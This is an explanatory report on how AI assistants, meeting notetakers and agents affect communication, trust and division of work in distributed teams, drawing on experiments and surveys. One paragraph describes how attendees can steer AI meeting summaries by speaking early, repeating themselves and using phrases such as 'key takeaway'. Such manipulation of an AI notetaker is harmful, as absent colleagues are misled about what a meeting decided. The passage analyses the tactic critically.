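For distributed teams, the pilot experiment mostly shows the importance of what information an AI can access. A private assistant that can search only its owner's mail and files is a partly informed AI. If each member of the selection committee had given such an assistant their own sheet, all the assistants would have ranked Gamma last. Their agreement would not have been independent evidence against Gamma, because their rankings would have been based largely on the same 16 shared facts.

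A more capable model would count that sheet the same way. It might, however, detect that its information could be incomplete and prompt the others to share what they know, which GPT-3.5 had no instructions to do. People can ask too, and before a team acts on an AI's recommendation, it is worth finding out which folders and channels the AI has searched and whose knowledge isn't in any of them.

A shared assistant with access to everyone's documents comes closer to the fully informed AI, but how close depends on what people write down. Alex's full list was complete and correct because the researchers wrote it. A real archive leaves out phone calls and hunches, and some of its documents will be out of date.

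People who work with private assistants seem to notice the problem. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a 100-minute session in which 12 Microsoft researchers, in three teams, tried to produce a paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. One team received a summary of hypotheses that Claude had drafted for a colleague, but it was full of acronyms the others couldn't follow. When asked what they would change, participants wanted a way to share sessions and a tool that would combine context from different members. No team wanted a stronger model. The pilot was small, under heavy time pressure and had no comparison group, so it shows what annoyed people but not whether a shared tool would have improved their decisions.

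### Learning from a meeting one missed

Teams share much of what they know only in calls, and when a team spans many time zones, someone is usually asleep during them. AI meeting notes are meant to give absent members this information, and increasingly to supply it to other AI tools. *AutoMeet* (2025), a proof of concept in automotive engineering, combines AI-written minutes with a central store of documents that staff can query through a chatbot. This could give a team's AI more complete information, but a mistake in the minutes can also resurface in later answers, long after people have forgotten the meeting.

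Such mistakes are common, at least in simulated meetings. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated 570 hours of artificial meetings at 160 invented organisations, which let them compare each summary with a known truth. They work for Otter.ai, which makes a notetaker. They tested one system built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, and another built on Google's Gemini 3 family.

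The OpenAI system assigned tasks to the right person 49% of the time from the audio alone, and the Gemini system did so 7% of the time. These figures rose to 69% and 63% when the systems also had slides, emails and samples of each speaker's voice. Adding only the systems' own notes from earlier meetings made almost no difference. The OpenAI system reproduced 68% of the important numbers from audio alone and 88% with the extra material, while the Gemini system reproduced at least 96% either way.

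Assigning a task to the wrong person in a meeting summary is worse than writing a clumsy sentence, because someone who missed the call may not learn that the task is hers. She is also unlikely to suspect the error, since an inaccurate summary can still read well. An AI judge gave the OpenAI system's audio-only summaries 4.60 for coherence but 3.10 for faithfulness to the meeting. The test meetings were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to summarise, although human raters shown short excerpts of a real and an artificial transcript side by side identified the artificial one only 56% of the time.

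Attendees can also influence AI meeting notes. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that they can get their points into a summary by speaking early, repeating themselves and using phrases such as "key takeaway" that match its headings. Attendees can remember that a point was disputed, but an absent colleague sees only that it is in the summary. The essay doesn't measure how often people try to influence summaries this way.

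Most evidence that summaries help absent members concerns speed and recall. Microsoft reported that early users of the first version of Copilot caught up on a missed meeting nearly four times faster. In its *AI and Productivity Report First Edition* (2023), Microsoft described the early studies as initial findings and promised more realistic ones, including trials in real organisations.

Language is another barrier for absent members. In *The Effect of Microsoft Copilot in a Multi-lingual Context*, Edelman and Ngwe asked native Japanese speakers to catch up on a recorded meeting in English. Half had only the video, and half could also use a Copilot summary and a chatbot that answered questions about the meeting. Those with Copilot answered 16.4% more multiple-choice questions correctly. They got 97.5% right, slightly more than the 94.8% scored by people who followed a similar meeting in Japanese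 with standard tools.

That result is encouraging for international teams, but it concerns individuals answering questions that someone else chose. A team member who must object to a decision, or add the fact that would reverse it, also needs to know what the group failed to discuss. There is very little evidence on this, and no published experiment seems to have measured the quality of decisions in a distributed team where some members relied on AI summaries or live translation.

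### Advice before or after the discussion

In a distributed team, the AI's recommendation is often the first opinion anyone sees, because colleagues may be asleep. This risks anchoring, where an early answer biases later judgements towards it.

The most direct test in teams is *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. In two laboratory experiments, teams made predictions with help from an algorithm. Teams that got its advice earlier adopted it more readily and made better decisions. They also made less effort to work out together which factors mattered and why. When the researchers lowered the algorithm's quality in the second experiment, early advice made decisions worse.

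A simple model shows how the effect can reverse. If a team follows advice with probability *a*, the advice is right with probability *q*, and the team is right with probability *t* when it decides for itself, then

chance of a right decision = a × q + (1 − a) × t

In an invented example, a team is right half the time when it decides by itself, and it follows early advice 80% of the time but late advice only 40%. If the advice is right nine times out of ten, the team makes the right decision 82% of the time with early advice and 66% with late advice. If the advice is right three times out of ten, the figures are 34% and 42%. Early advice may also lower *t*, the team's accuracy when it decides by itself, because the team will have thought less about the problem.

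Studies of individuals also find that people use advice more when it comes early. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched videos of game-show contestants and predicted whether the contestants would cooperate. Participants relied significantly more on an algorithm's warnings when they received them before the video rather than after it.

The model assumes that people follow good and bad advice equally often. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect when they had made their own diagnosis first. One group received the advice alongside the clinical information, a second received it after an initial diagnosis, and a control group received none. The second group examined cases more thoroughly and performed best, while the control group performed worst. These physicians worked alone,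 however, and team members may find it harder to change their minds when several of them have already agreed in public.

Early help from AI seems more useful when it consists of facts. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) gave 47 four-person teams a hidden profile task on Zoom, which was to rank five energy drinks by likely profit. A scripted chatbot posted three important facts, each already known to some members, in either the first or the second half of a 15-minute discussion. Teams that got the facts early scored an average of 8.24 out of 12, compared with 6.54 for teams that got them late. The early teams also rated their human teammates' information as more valuable, and Yan and Gurkan suggest that the chatbot's example encouraged people to share.

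A simpler explanation is that the late chatbot posted its last fact about three and a half minutes before the end, which left little time to use it. The experiment also had no teams without a chatbot. Its reported test statistic doesn't match its p-value, although the averages and spreads still point to a difference that chance would seldom produce.

Together, these studies suggest letting the AI supply missing facts early but holding back its recommendation until people have thought about the decision themselves. A team could ask each member to post what they know about the options before anyone opens the AI's advice, which works across time zones because nobody has to be online at the same time. Asking members to post their favourites as well would probably be a mistake, since bargaining over first preferences is one reason groups miss hidden profiles. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence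 in a distributed team.

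## What AI does to talk and trust between colleagues

Colleagues learn whom to rely on partly by talking about work. When someone answers a question well or builds on another person's suggestion, both become a little more willing to approach each other next time. AI can change this by joining the team's conversation and taking up attention that people would have given each other, or by answering questions that would otherwise have gone to a colleague. Researchers have run experiments on the first, but most of the evidence on the second comes from surveys.

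### An AI in the group chat

In autumn 2025, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked small groups of undergraduates to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber. The groups had 18 minutes to decide by text chat, and partway through they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and was instructed to act as a peer. The researchers posted their paper, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, in July 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports its main figures.

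| Average per student | With an AI teammate | In all-human teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness: how much the student took up what teammates wrote | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact: how much teammates took up what the student wrote | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging: feeling valued, accepted and connected | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two scores come from Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares each person's messages with their own earlier ones and with everyone else's. Both were about a third lower in teams with an AI. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Students with an AI also reported lower status, meaning a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice, and this difference remained significant after the correction.

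In each of its 16 teams, the AI wrote more than anyone else, but its messages contained significantly less new information than the students' did. The students still took up its ideas about as much as each other's. They wrote less per person than students in all-human teams, even though their teams had fewer people. Their messages contained as much new information as those in all-human teams, so the main change was in how they responded to one another.

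The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52). If each of the 16 teams is one data point, the true correlation could plausibly be between almost zero and about −0.8. The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team widened during the session, and concluded that the harm is immediate. With so few teams and only 18 minutes, they could easily have missed a gradual change.

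A more serious problem is that students in all-human teams had two people to respond to, while those with an AI had one. The study had no teams of two students without an AI, which would have shown how much of the difference came from team size. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, makes this point and adds that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its talkativeness caused the harm. They also capped its messages at 50 tokens (under 40 words) and had no strong measure of how well teams decided. Graffius is a consultant who promotes his own framework for human–AI teams, but these objections are sound. He concludes that the study shows the cost of one talkative AI that had little to add.

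Other student experiments had similar results. An earlier study from the same group, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), reports that a GPT-4 teammate often guided the team's planning and decisions but stayed socially detached. *Coordinating Minds*, a 2026 conference poster, describes a randomised trial in which students worked by online chat. Human-only teams reported significantly more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than teams with an AI.

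### Five weeks with the same AI

Strangers who meet for 18 minutes have no relationship to protect or time to adjust, so *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams as they worked with an AI teammate by text chat for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and chose when to speak, but the software limited it to roughly 30% of the messages so that it wouldn't crowd people out.

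Nine teams had a version of the AI that challenged quick agreement and raised overlooked views. The other eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out ignored contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions. Students rated the supportive AI less helpful in every session, by 1.57 SD overall, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

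Yet the teams with the supportive AI came to think better of their own collaboration. After each session, students rated whether their team had combined different ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive AI started below the others on this measure and finished above them. Their recorded reflections also became more positive.

One explanation is that the AI's invitations slowly made quieter members more comfortable. Another is that the students bonded over an AI they found useless. Teams that rated it less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), but with 17 teams, the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. They also changed the AI's instructions after the first week, lost one session to a technical fault and found the pattern in the same data they used to test it.

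Every team had an AI, so the study can't show whether the social harm seen in the rescue experiment fades with time. It suggests that user ratings are a poor guide to how an AI affects a team. Students found the AI more helpful in weeks when it wrote more, but participants in the rescue experiment felt less valued when it took up more of the conversation. A company that chose its AI teammate by satisfaction scores might pick one that takes up too much of the conversation.

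### The AI's manner

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI's manner on a larger scale. In August and September 2025 they recruited 905 adults online, most in full-time work, and put them into groups of three. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot. In some groups, one or two members were AIs with either a supportive or a contrarian manner. The researchers didn't tell participants that anyone might be an AI.

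Participants correctly identified 31% of the AIs, but they also mistook 28% of the humans for AIs, so they could barely tell the difference. Nearly everyone paired with an AI in the advertising experiment recognised it, probably because people have more chances to notice an AI in 40 minutes of joint work than in ten minutes of chat.

A single contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up or admit a mistake, by 0.67 SD compared with all-human groups. Raters who didn't know which groups had an AI also scored those discussions 0.86 SD lower. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 SD but had no clear effect on psychological safety. The main results held after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well people had spotted the AIs. Workplace AI teammates are normally labelled as AI, so these results are more useful as evidence about tone than about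 deception.

The contrarian AI had mixed effects on groups. On the survival task, which has an expert answer, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved their rankings by 0.88 SD more than people from all-human groups. Hidden profile groups often need someone to challenge the early favourite, and a member who does so may improve the answer while making the discussion less pleasant. The raters' scoring scheme also rewarded engagement and synthesis, which a persistent dissenter makes harder.

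### Borrowing the AI's words

An AI can also influence how people talk to each other without taking part in the discussion. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) put 69 people into 20 teams, which spent 40 minutes on video calls working out the rules of a treasure puzzle. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed intervals with helpful or useless hints, in a human or a robotic voice. Its messages were recordings, so it couldn't respond to anyone and was much simpler than a current AI.

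Teams settle on shared words for things anyway, so it isn't enough to show that they used the assistant's words more often as time passed. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change that would probably have happened without the assistant:

effect = change in use of the assistant's words for things it has just mentioned − change in use of its words for things it hasn't just mentioned

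In an invented example, a team calls the jewels "gems" 40% of the time before a message that uses the word and 60% afterwards. Over the same few minutes, the team's use of the assistant's words for other objects rises from 50% to 55%. The effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The method assumes that without the message, the team's wording for both sets of objects would have changed by the same amount.

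In the experiment, the average effect was 6 points for the main elements of the puzzle. It was about 14 points when the assistant had a human voice and 3 when it had a robotic one. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77% of participants didn't regard it as a team member.

How often people said "we" also depended on the voice. Teams said it often when a human voice gave helpful hints and rarely when a human voice gave useless ones. By the researchers' pronoun-based measure, teams with a useless robot were the closest. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people united against an obvious outsider, much as students in the five-week study may have bonded over an unhelpful AI. Each condition had only five teams, so this is only a lead worth following up.

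In a separate experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer customer complaints. The researchers had set it to sound either warm or formal. In a face-to-face interview afterwards, participants' utterances contained an average of 3.00 words that their own version of the AI had used, compared with 2.79 that the other version had used. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra word every five utterances.

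Shared words make coordination easier, but they are only indirect evidence about trust. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. They argue that AI differs because its wording varies and nobody can review it all in advance.

### Questions that go to AI first

A manager at a building materials company told a researcher: "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot." SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) repeats the remark from *Harvard Business Review* alongside figures from a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. They questioned just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries:

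- 83% said AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information.
- 37% said it does so for a routine conversation or check-in.
- 20% habitually go to AI instead of their colleagues.
- 49% said teammates come to them less often because those teammates ask AI first.

The first and third figures suggest that most people use AI in place of colleagues only for quick look-ups. The last figure is less certain, because respondents can notice that they get fewer questions but can't tell whether their colleagues are asking AI instead.

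*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the researchers' article, which says that the more people turned to AI, the more trust and coordination "seemed to erode". Werdmuller puts the drop at 20% or more. A one-time survey compares different people, so it can't show that anyone's trust dropped. People who already distrust their colleagues have a good reason to ask AI instead. Overwork or fear of redundancy could both increase AI use and damage trust, and someone having a bad month may give gloomy answers to every question about their team.

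People who ask AI first can report less trust than others even if AI hasn't changed anyone's trust. In an invented example, 100 of 200 workers are in teams where everyone rates trust at 3 out of 7, and the other 100 are in teams where everyone rates it at 6. Sixty people in the low-trust teams ask AI first, compared with 20 in the high-trust teams. The average trust rating among people who ask AI first is then 3.75, which is 25% lower than the average of 5.0 among everyone else.

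The same problem also affects the survey's finding that 71% of daily AI users called their team highly specialised, compared with 56% of infrequent users. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers think this is a false impression, created by working with a tool that seems to know everything. But specialists may simply use AI more.

A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would give AI to whole teams on randomly chosen dates and measure how often members ask each other questions and how much they trust one another, both before and after.

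BetterUp also has a commercial interest in finding that AI weakens relationships. It sells coaching, and its co-founder Alexi Robichaux co-wrote, with four others, the article that Werdmuller quotes. BetterUp's *The Case for Conditions* (2026) tells employers that their AI investment will perform only as well as their "people investment" allows. The survey may still be right, and a university lab took part in it, but BetterUp's interest is a reason to want the same result from someone else.

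FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a similar shift in a global poll by MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests. Of the employees who regularly use AI, 74% now ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers said they seek second opinions from colleagues less often. Losing a second opinion probably matters more than losing a factual answer, since a colleague who gives an opinion may also notice that the question is wrong. Respondents weren't generally unhappy about the change, with 71% saying AI had made them more self-sufficient and 62% feeling more confident making decisions by themselves.

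### Exchanges that nobody misses

AI may protect relationships between colleagues by handling questions that would otherwise annoy them. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* quotes an economist who finds that colleagues are now "a little annoyed" by questions that a quick search could have answered. The same person can feel both relief and loss at relying less on colleagues, and the article also quotes an engineer who likes working with people and finds it sad to "need" them less.

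There is better evidence that AI can improve people's mood and reduce the effort of being sociable. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a one-day study at Procter & Gamble, found that people who used AI reported more positive emotions. The United Nations University (UNU) summarised what appears to be an earlier version of the advertising experiment, in which people working with an AI sent 23% fewer social messages than those working with another person and spent more of their conversation on the content of the ads.

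Colleagues who will work together for years may need some small talk, because it gives them a reason to assume good faith when a message sounds curt or a deadline slips. For two strangers who will never meet again, it mostly takes up time. A one-day experiment can measure the time saved by skipping small talk, but it is too short to measure the trust that might have formed. It is also unclear whether most people feel a loss, since the majority of frequent AI users told Gallup that AI hadn't changed their collaboration.

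AI use can also affect trust when colleagues find out about it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports a controlled experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers judged colleagues who disclosed AI use to be far lazier than those who didn't, even though the work was identical. Participants were also 24 percentage points less likely to recommend colleagues who disclosed AI use for prominent projects. This was a vendor's study, but its experimental design can support a claim about cause. If people respond by hiding their AI use, colleagues lose a clue about which work needs closer checking.

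### Why remote teams may be more exposed

None of these studies compares remote teams with teams in one office, so it is only an inference that distance makes the problem worse. The inference depends on small questions making up much of a remote team's contact, while people in an office also see each other at lunch and in the corridor, whether or not they need anything.

Suppose two office colleagues have 20 exchanges a week and a remote pair has eight, and five of each pair's exchanges are small questions. If AI answers three of those five, contact falls by 15% in the office and by 38% for the remote pair. In the clinic software team, the question about late cancellations would have been the only exchange between Bengaluru and Vancouver that week, but co-pilots handled it, so the two sides had no contact.

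Remote workers also have more reason to ask AI. SmarterArticles cites a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which the most common reason for choosing AI over a colleague, given by 42%, was that it is available around the clock. This must matter more when colleagues work in different time zones. But when someone asks a private co-pilot instead of a colleague, the team misses a chance to learn who knows what. When one colleague asks another, the person asking learns who has the answer, the person answering learns what the other is working on, and everyone else can learn both if the exchange is in a shared channel.

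AI could also have the opposite effect. If AI answers the simple questions overnight, a team with one shared hour a day can spend that hour on harder ones. This depends on people using the hour to talk and on the AI's answers being right.

In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people to react to scenarios in which AI helped with online teamwork. One participant feared that if you relied on AI to say uncomfortable things, you might "unintentionally train yourself to not ask questions" without it. Participants were more relaxed about AI handling minor requests, such as asking someone to turn on captions. For requests that would take up a colleague's time, one participant preferred to ask directly so that they could negotiate.

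Werdmuller recommends that remote teams make it normal to ask for help in channels that everyone can read. He also suggests short live meetings in which each person mentions what they need. These are one technologist's suggestions and no trial has tested them, but they take little time. An engineer in Bengaluru who asked a co-pilot about late cancellations could still post its answer in the team's channel and ask whether it was right, and the researcher in Vancouver would need about a minute to correct it.

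## How AI redraws who does what

When people take their questions to AI first, the colleague who used to answer them gets some time back. She can spend it on her own work, or she can support more people, in which case the organisation needs fewer experts like her. Economists modelled this choice two decades before ChatGPT, in work on knowledge hierarchies.

### One expert and many workers

Garicano (2000) argued in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* that a hierarchy makes sense when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest to a specialist.

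In a simple version, each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share *F* of them. The expert spends a fraction *h* of her day on each problem that reaches her. With *n* workers, questions take up *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) of her day, so the most workers she can support is

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F))

If each question takes a fifth of an expert's day (*h* = 0.2) and workers solve half their problems themselves, one expert can support ten workers. If AI raises the share they solve to three quarters, the expert can support twenty.

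The gain may be smaller in practice, because the questions AI removes are probably the easy ones. If the remaining questions take twice as long to answer, the expert can again support only ten people. The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. The engineers in the clinic software team didn't, because a co-pilot had filled the gap in the specification with a wrong answer. Suppose AI raises the share of problems that workers solve from 50% to 65%, and they accept wrong answers from it on another 10%. The expert then gets a quarter of the problems, the same as if workers were solving 75%, and she can't tell the difference from the number of questions she gets.

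A correct answer from AI is worth more to a distributed team than the formula implies, because the formula includes only the expert's time. A worker in another time zone may also have to wait overnight for the expert's reply.

### AI that acts alone and AI that only assists

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of a whole economy organised this way. Each person has a fixed level of knowledge, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. The formula above determines how many workers an expert can help. Firms can also rent AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much people and AI can work together.

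An autonomous AI can both do routine work and give advice. If it knows about as much as the people who previously did routine work, the best experts switch to supervising AI agents. Some routine workers move up into problem-solving, and those who stay in routine work get help from less knowledgeable people than before. If the AI knows as much as the former experts, it advises the least knowledgeable workers, and some of those experts move into routine work. In both cases, some of the most knowledgeable people gain, and anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's loses.

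A non-autonomous AI, which can only advise, helps the least knowledgeable people most because it solves problems for them without competing for their work. In one of the paper's illustrations, a solved problem is worth 1, an answer takes half the adviser's working time (*h* = 0.5), and the AI can solve 85% of problems. The paper's formulas imply that someone who can solve nothing alone earns 0.85 with an AI that only assists and 0.425 with one that could also work alone. An AI that only assists has no other use, so competition drives its price to zero. An AI that can work alone could earn 0.85 by doing so, so the two workers it can advise must together pay that amount for its help. Total output is still higher with autonomous AI because no computing power sits idle.

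Ide and Talamàs think this may explain why studies disagree about who benefits from AI. Many of the experiments that found weaker workers gained the most were tests of assistants, and an agent that finishes whole tasks may do more for the workers who are best at directing it. Most real systems fall between the two.

The model is less reliable for any single team. It ranks all knowledge on one scale, so an expert can solve everything a worker can. In the clinic software team, the customer researcher knew something about clinics that the others could not have worked out from engineering skill alone.

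### Open-source maintainers with GitHub Copilot

Open-source software is a good place to test these ideas because people in different places write most of it, and the code-hosting site GitHub records what they do. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues studied maintainers, the people in charge of a project, in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024). Maintainers write code, answer support requests and review changes that strangers propose. In an earlier draft, *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), the researchers called them "linchpins" because a project stalls when they have too much to do.

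The data cover 187,489 developers weekly from July 2022 to July 2024. The AI was GitHub Copilot, which at the time ran on a GPT-3 model and suggested code as people typed. Most users had to pay for it, but GitHub gave it free to maintainers whose projects made the cut-off in a secret ranking. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which treats any jump in behaviour at that point as an effect of free access.

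Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44% of a developer's recorded activity. Project management, which includes handling reported problems and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points from about 40%. Eastwood, in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, describes these as shares of time, but they are shares of actions, and some actions take much longer than others. Both effects shrank after the first year but did not disappear.

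Work also became more solitary, which Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, described to Eastwood as a "retreat away from teamwork". Most of the extra coding consisted of changes that developers uploaded directly. They made slightly fewer pull requests, which ask someone else to accept a change. Developers with free access worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22. They also tried about 15 more projects that were new to them.

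The shift was larger among developers of lower ability, which the researchers estimated from measures such as followers and years on GitHub. This loosely fits the prediction that an assistant helps the less knowledgeable most. But everyone in the main comparison helped maintain a popular project, so "lower ability" doesn't mean beginner. A change in what these developers did also doesn't necessarily mean they benefited.

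The effects look too large for the number of people who used the tool. Free access raised the share of developers who tried Copilot by only about six points, from 10% to 16%. If those extra users caused the whole ten-point fall in the average share of project management, each would have had to cut their own share by more than 160 points, which is impossible. Either free access had a bigger effect on use than this figure suggests, or something else also changes at the cut-off. The researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated the ranking, and two other statistical methods gave similar results, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

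The study also covered only public projects. Nearly half of Copilot use happened in weeks when the developer had no activity on public projects. Some of the apparent drop in work with colleagues could therefore be a move to private projects, where developers may still have worked with others.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 companies

Office workers have less freedom than open-source developers to choose what they work on and with whom. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the study followed them for six months. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the tool. The data came from software logs, which show how long people spent on email, meetings and documents but not what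 they wrote. The main results combine remote and in-office staff.

Access to Copilot cut email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Many people seldom opened it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who used it in at least half of the weeks:

| | Average before | Change for regular users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email (hours a week) | 11.7 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours (hours a week) | 2.2 | −0.8 |
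| Half-hour or longer blocks without email (hours a week) | 26.2 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings (hours a week) | 5.2 | +0.2, not significant |
| Documents completed (per week) | 0.76 | +0.07, not significant |
| Time to complete a document without other contributors (hours elapsed) | 158 | +1, not significant |
| Time to complete a document with other contributors (hours elapsed) | 288 | −73 |

These estimates attribute the entire gain to regular users, so they are somewhat too high if occasional users also saved time. People replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same work faster.

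Meetings didn't get shorter, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that teams may have moved activities such as brainstorming into meetings because meetings had improved, which would offset any time saved. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they hardly did.

Dillon and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people can change their own habits sooner than shared ones. Anyone can let Copilot summarise their inbox without asking permission, and can stop if it doesn't work. Shortening a weekly call requires everyone on it to agree. For example, if five people each had an 80% chance of accepting a change and decided independently, the chance that all five would accept is only 33%. The benefits are also uneven, since someone with Copilot can skip the call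 and read the summary, while a colleague without it loses the discussion. The median participant had just one close colleague with access to Copilot.

This could also explain why open-source developers apparently changed how they worked with others while office workers did not. A volunteer can ignore a request and start a project alone, but an employee who stops attending the team's weekly call will have to explain why. For a team with one shared hour a day, the call held in that hour may be the hardest habit to change.

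The results for documents complicate the explanation, because only those with several contributors were clearly finished faster, by about three days out of 12. The main author may have used Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits, and doing so needs nobody's agreement even though the work is shared. Copilot's effect therefore seems to depend on whether other people have to change their behaviour.

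Having more Copilot-using colleagues made no statistically significant difference to how much people changed, though it should have led to more change if coordination is the obstacle. But even in the half of the sample with the most such colleagues, an average of only 37% of close co-workers had access, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a whole team gets the tool. Employers seem to influence even private habits. The average participant used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the least enthusiastic company and in 75% at the most enthusiastic.

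### From doing to directing

The assistants in both studies mostly suggested or summarised text. Current agents can work on a task alone for hours, which leaves people to set the task and judge the result. The most detailed accounts of this change come from AI companies, which have early access to the best models and an interest in showing that those models work.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. One said at least 70% of the job was now reviewing and revising code instead of writing it, and others described themselves as managers of AI agents. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The answers weren't anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated the benefits.

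The company's logs show the same trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude's coding tool took in a session without human input rose from an average of about 10 to 21. The number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

Anthropic's staff also took on work outside their specialities, much as AI narrowed the gap between departments at Procter & Gamble. One engineer who normally works on the systems behind a product built a complex interface with Claude, which surprised the designers. Another said that what used to be a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could become a working session of a couple of hours. A distributed team might gain even more from fewer handovers, although a specialist may still have to check the result.

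OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. This measures running time, so hours spent on a failed approach count as much as hours spent on a successful one. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents.

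OpenAI also has evidence that fewer questions are reaching experts, as the theory predicts. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026. One team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve its systems. Posts in a main support channel fell too, and the company doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the traffic.

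How many agents one person can direct depends heavily on the task. In newer OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Garicano's formula gives a rough estimate of how many agents a supervisor could direct. If each agent does one task a day and each failure takes her a fifth of a day to fix, she could direct about 24 agents on the first kind of work and seven on the second. These figures assume she learns of every failure without spending time on checking. If checking each result takes a twentieth of a day, the numbers fall to about 11 and five. Even if the agents never failed, she could direct only 20, because checking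 their results would fill her day.

The evidence that teams have become busier is stronger than the evidence that they have become smaller or flatter. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it, including useful tools that nobody had time to build before. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although their computing power had also grown. The office workers with Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, completed no more documents and did less email outside working hours. This may be because their tool was older and more limited.

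The evidence for smaller teams is mostly the drop in collaborators on GitHub and individual examples, such as the bank engineer who did a project planned for four people. Hoffmann and colleagues think AI could flatten hierarchies by letting managers return to hands-on work, but they didn't measure the number of management layers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports it.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about the qualities they value in human co-workers or in AI. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should take the initiative or own the outcome of its work. If teammates disagree about this, two of them may each think the other is supervising the AI agent.

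### What junior members no longer do

AI often takes over the tasks that junior staff used to learn from. OpenAI called its goal for September 2026 an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company reports that it has reached the goal.

Juniors in a knowledge hierarchy stand to lose expert help when AI lets them solve more problems themselves. If AI raises the share of problems that workers solve from half to three quarters, one expert can support twice as many people, but each gets half as much of her time, or two hours in a 40-hour week instead of four. This does no harm in Ide and Talamàs's model, where everyone's knowledge is fixed, but in a real organisation some people have to learn enough to become the next experts.

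Ide and Talamàs cite two cases in which AI changed junior professionals' work in opposite ways. Matthew Beane and Callen Anthony found that junior analysts in investment banks were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once brought them together. A 2022 survey of merger lawyers found that AI had taken over routine document review and that junior lawyers were spending more time with clients and on legal analysis. The difference may depend on whether the organisation gives juniors harder work when the routine work disappears.

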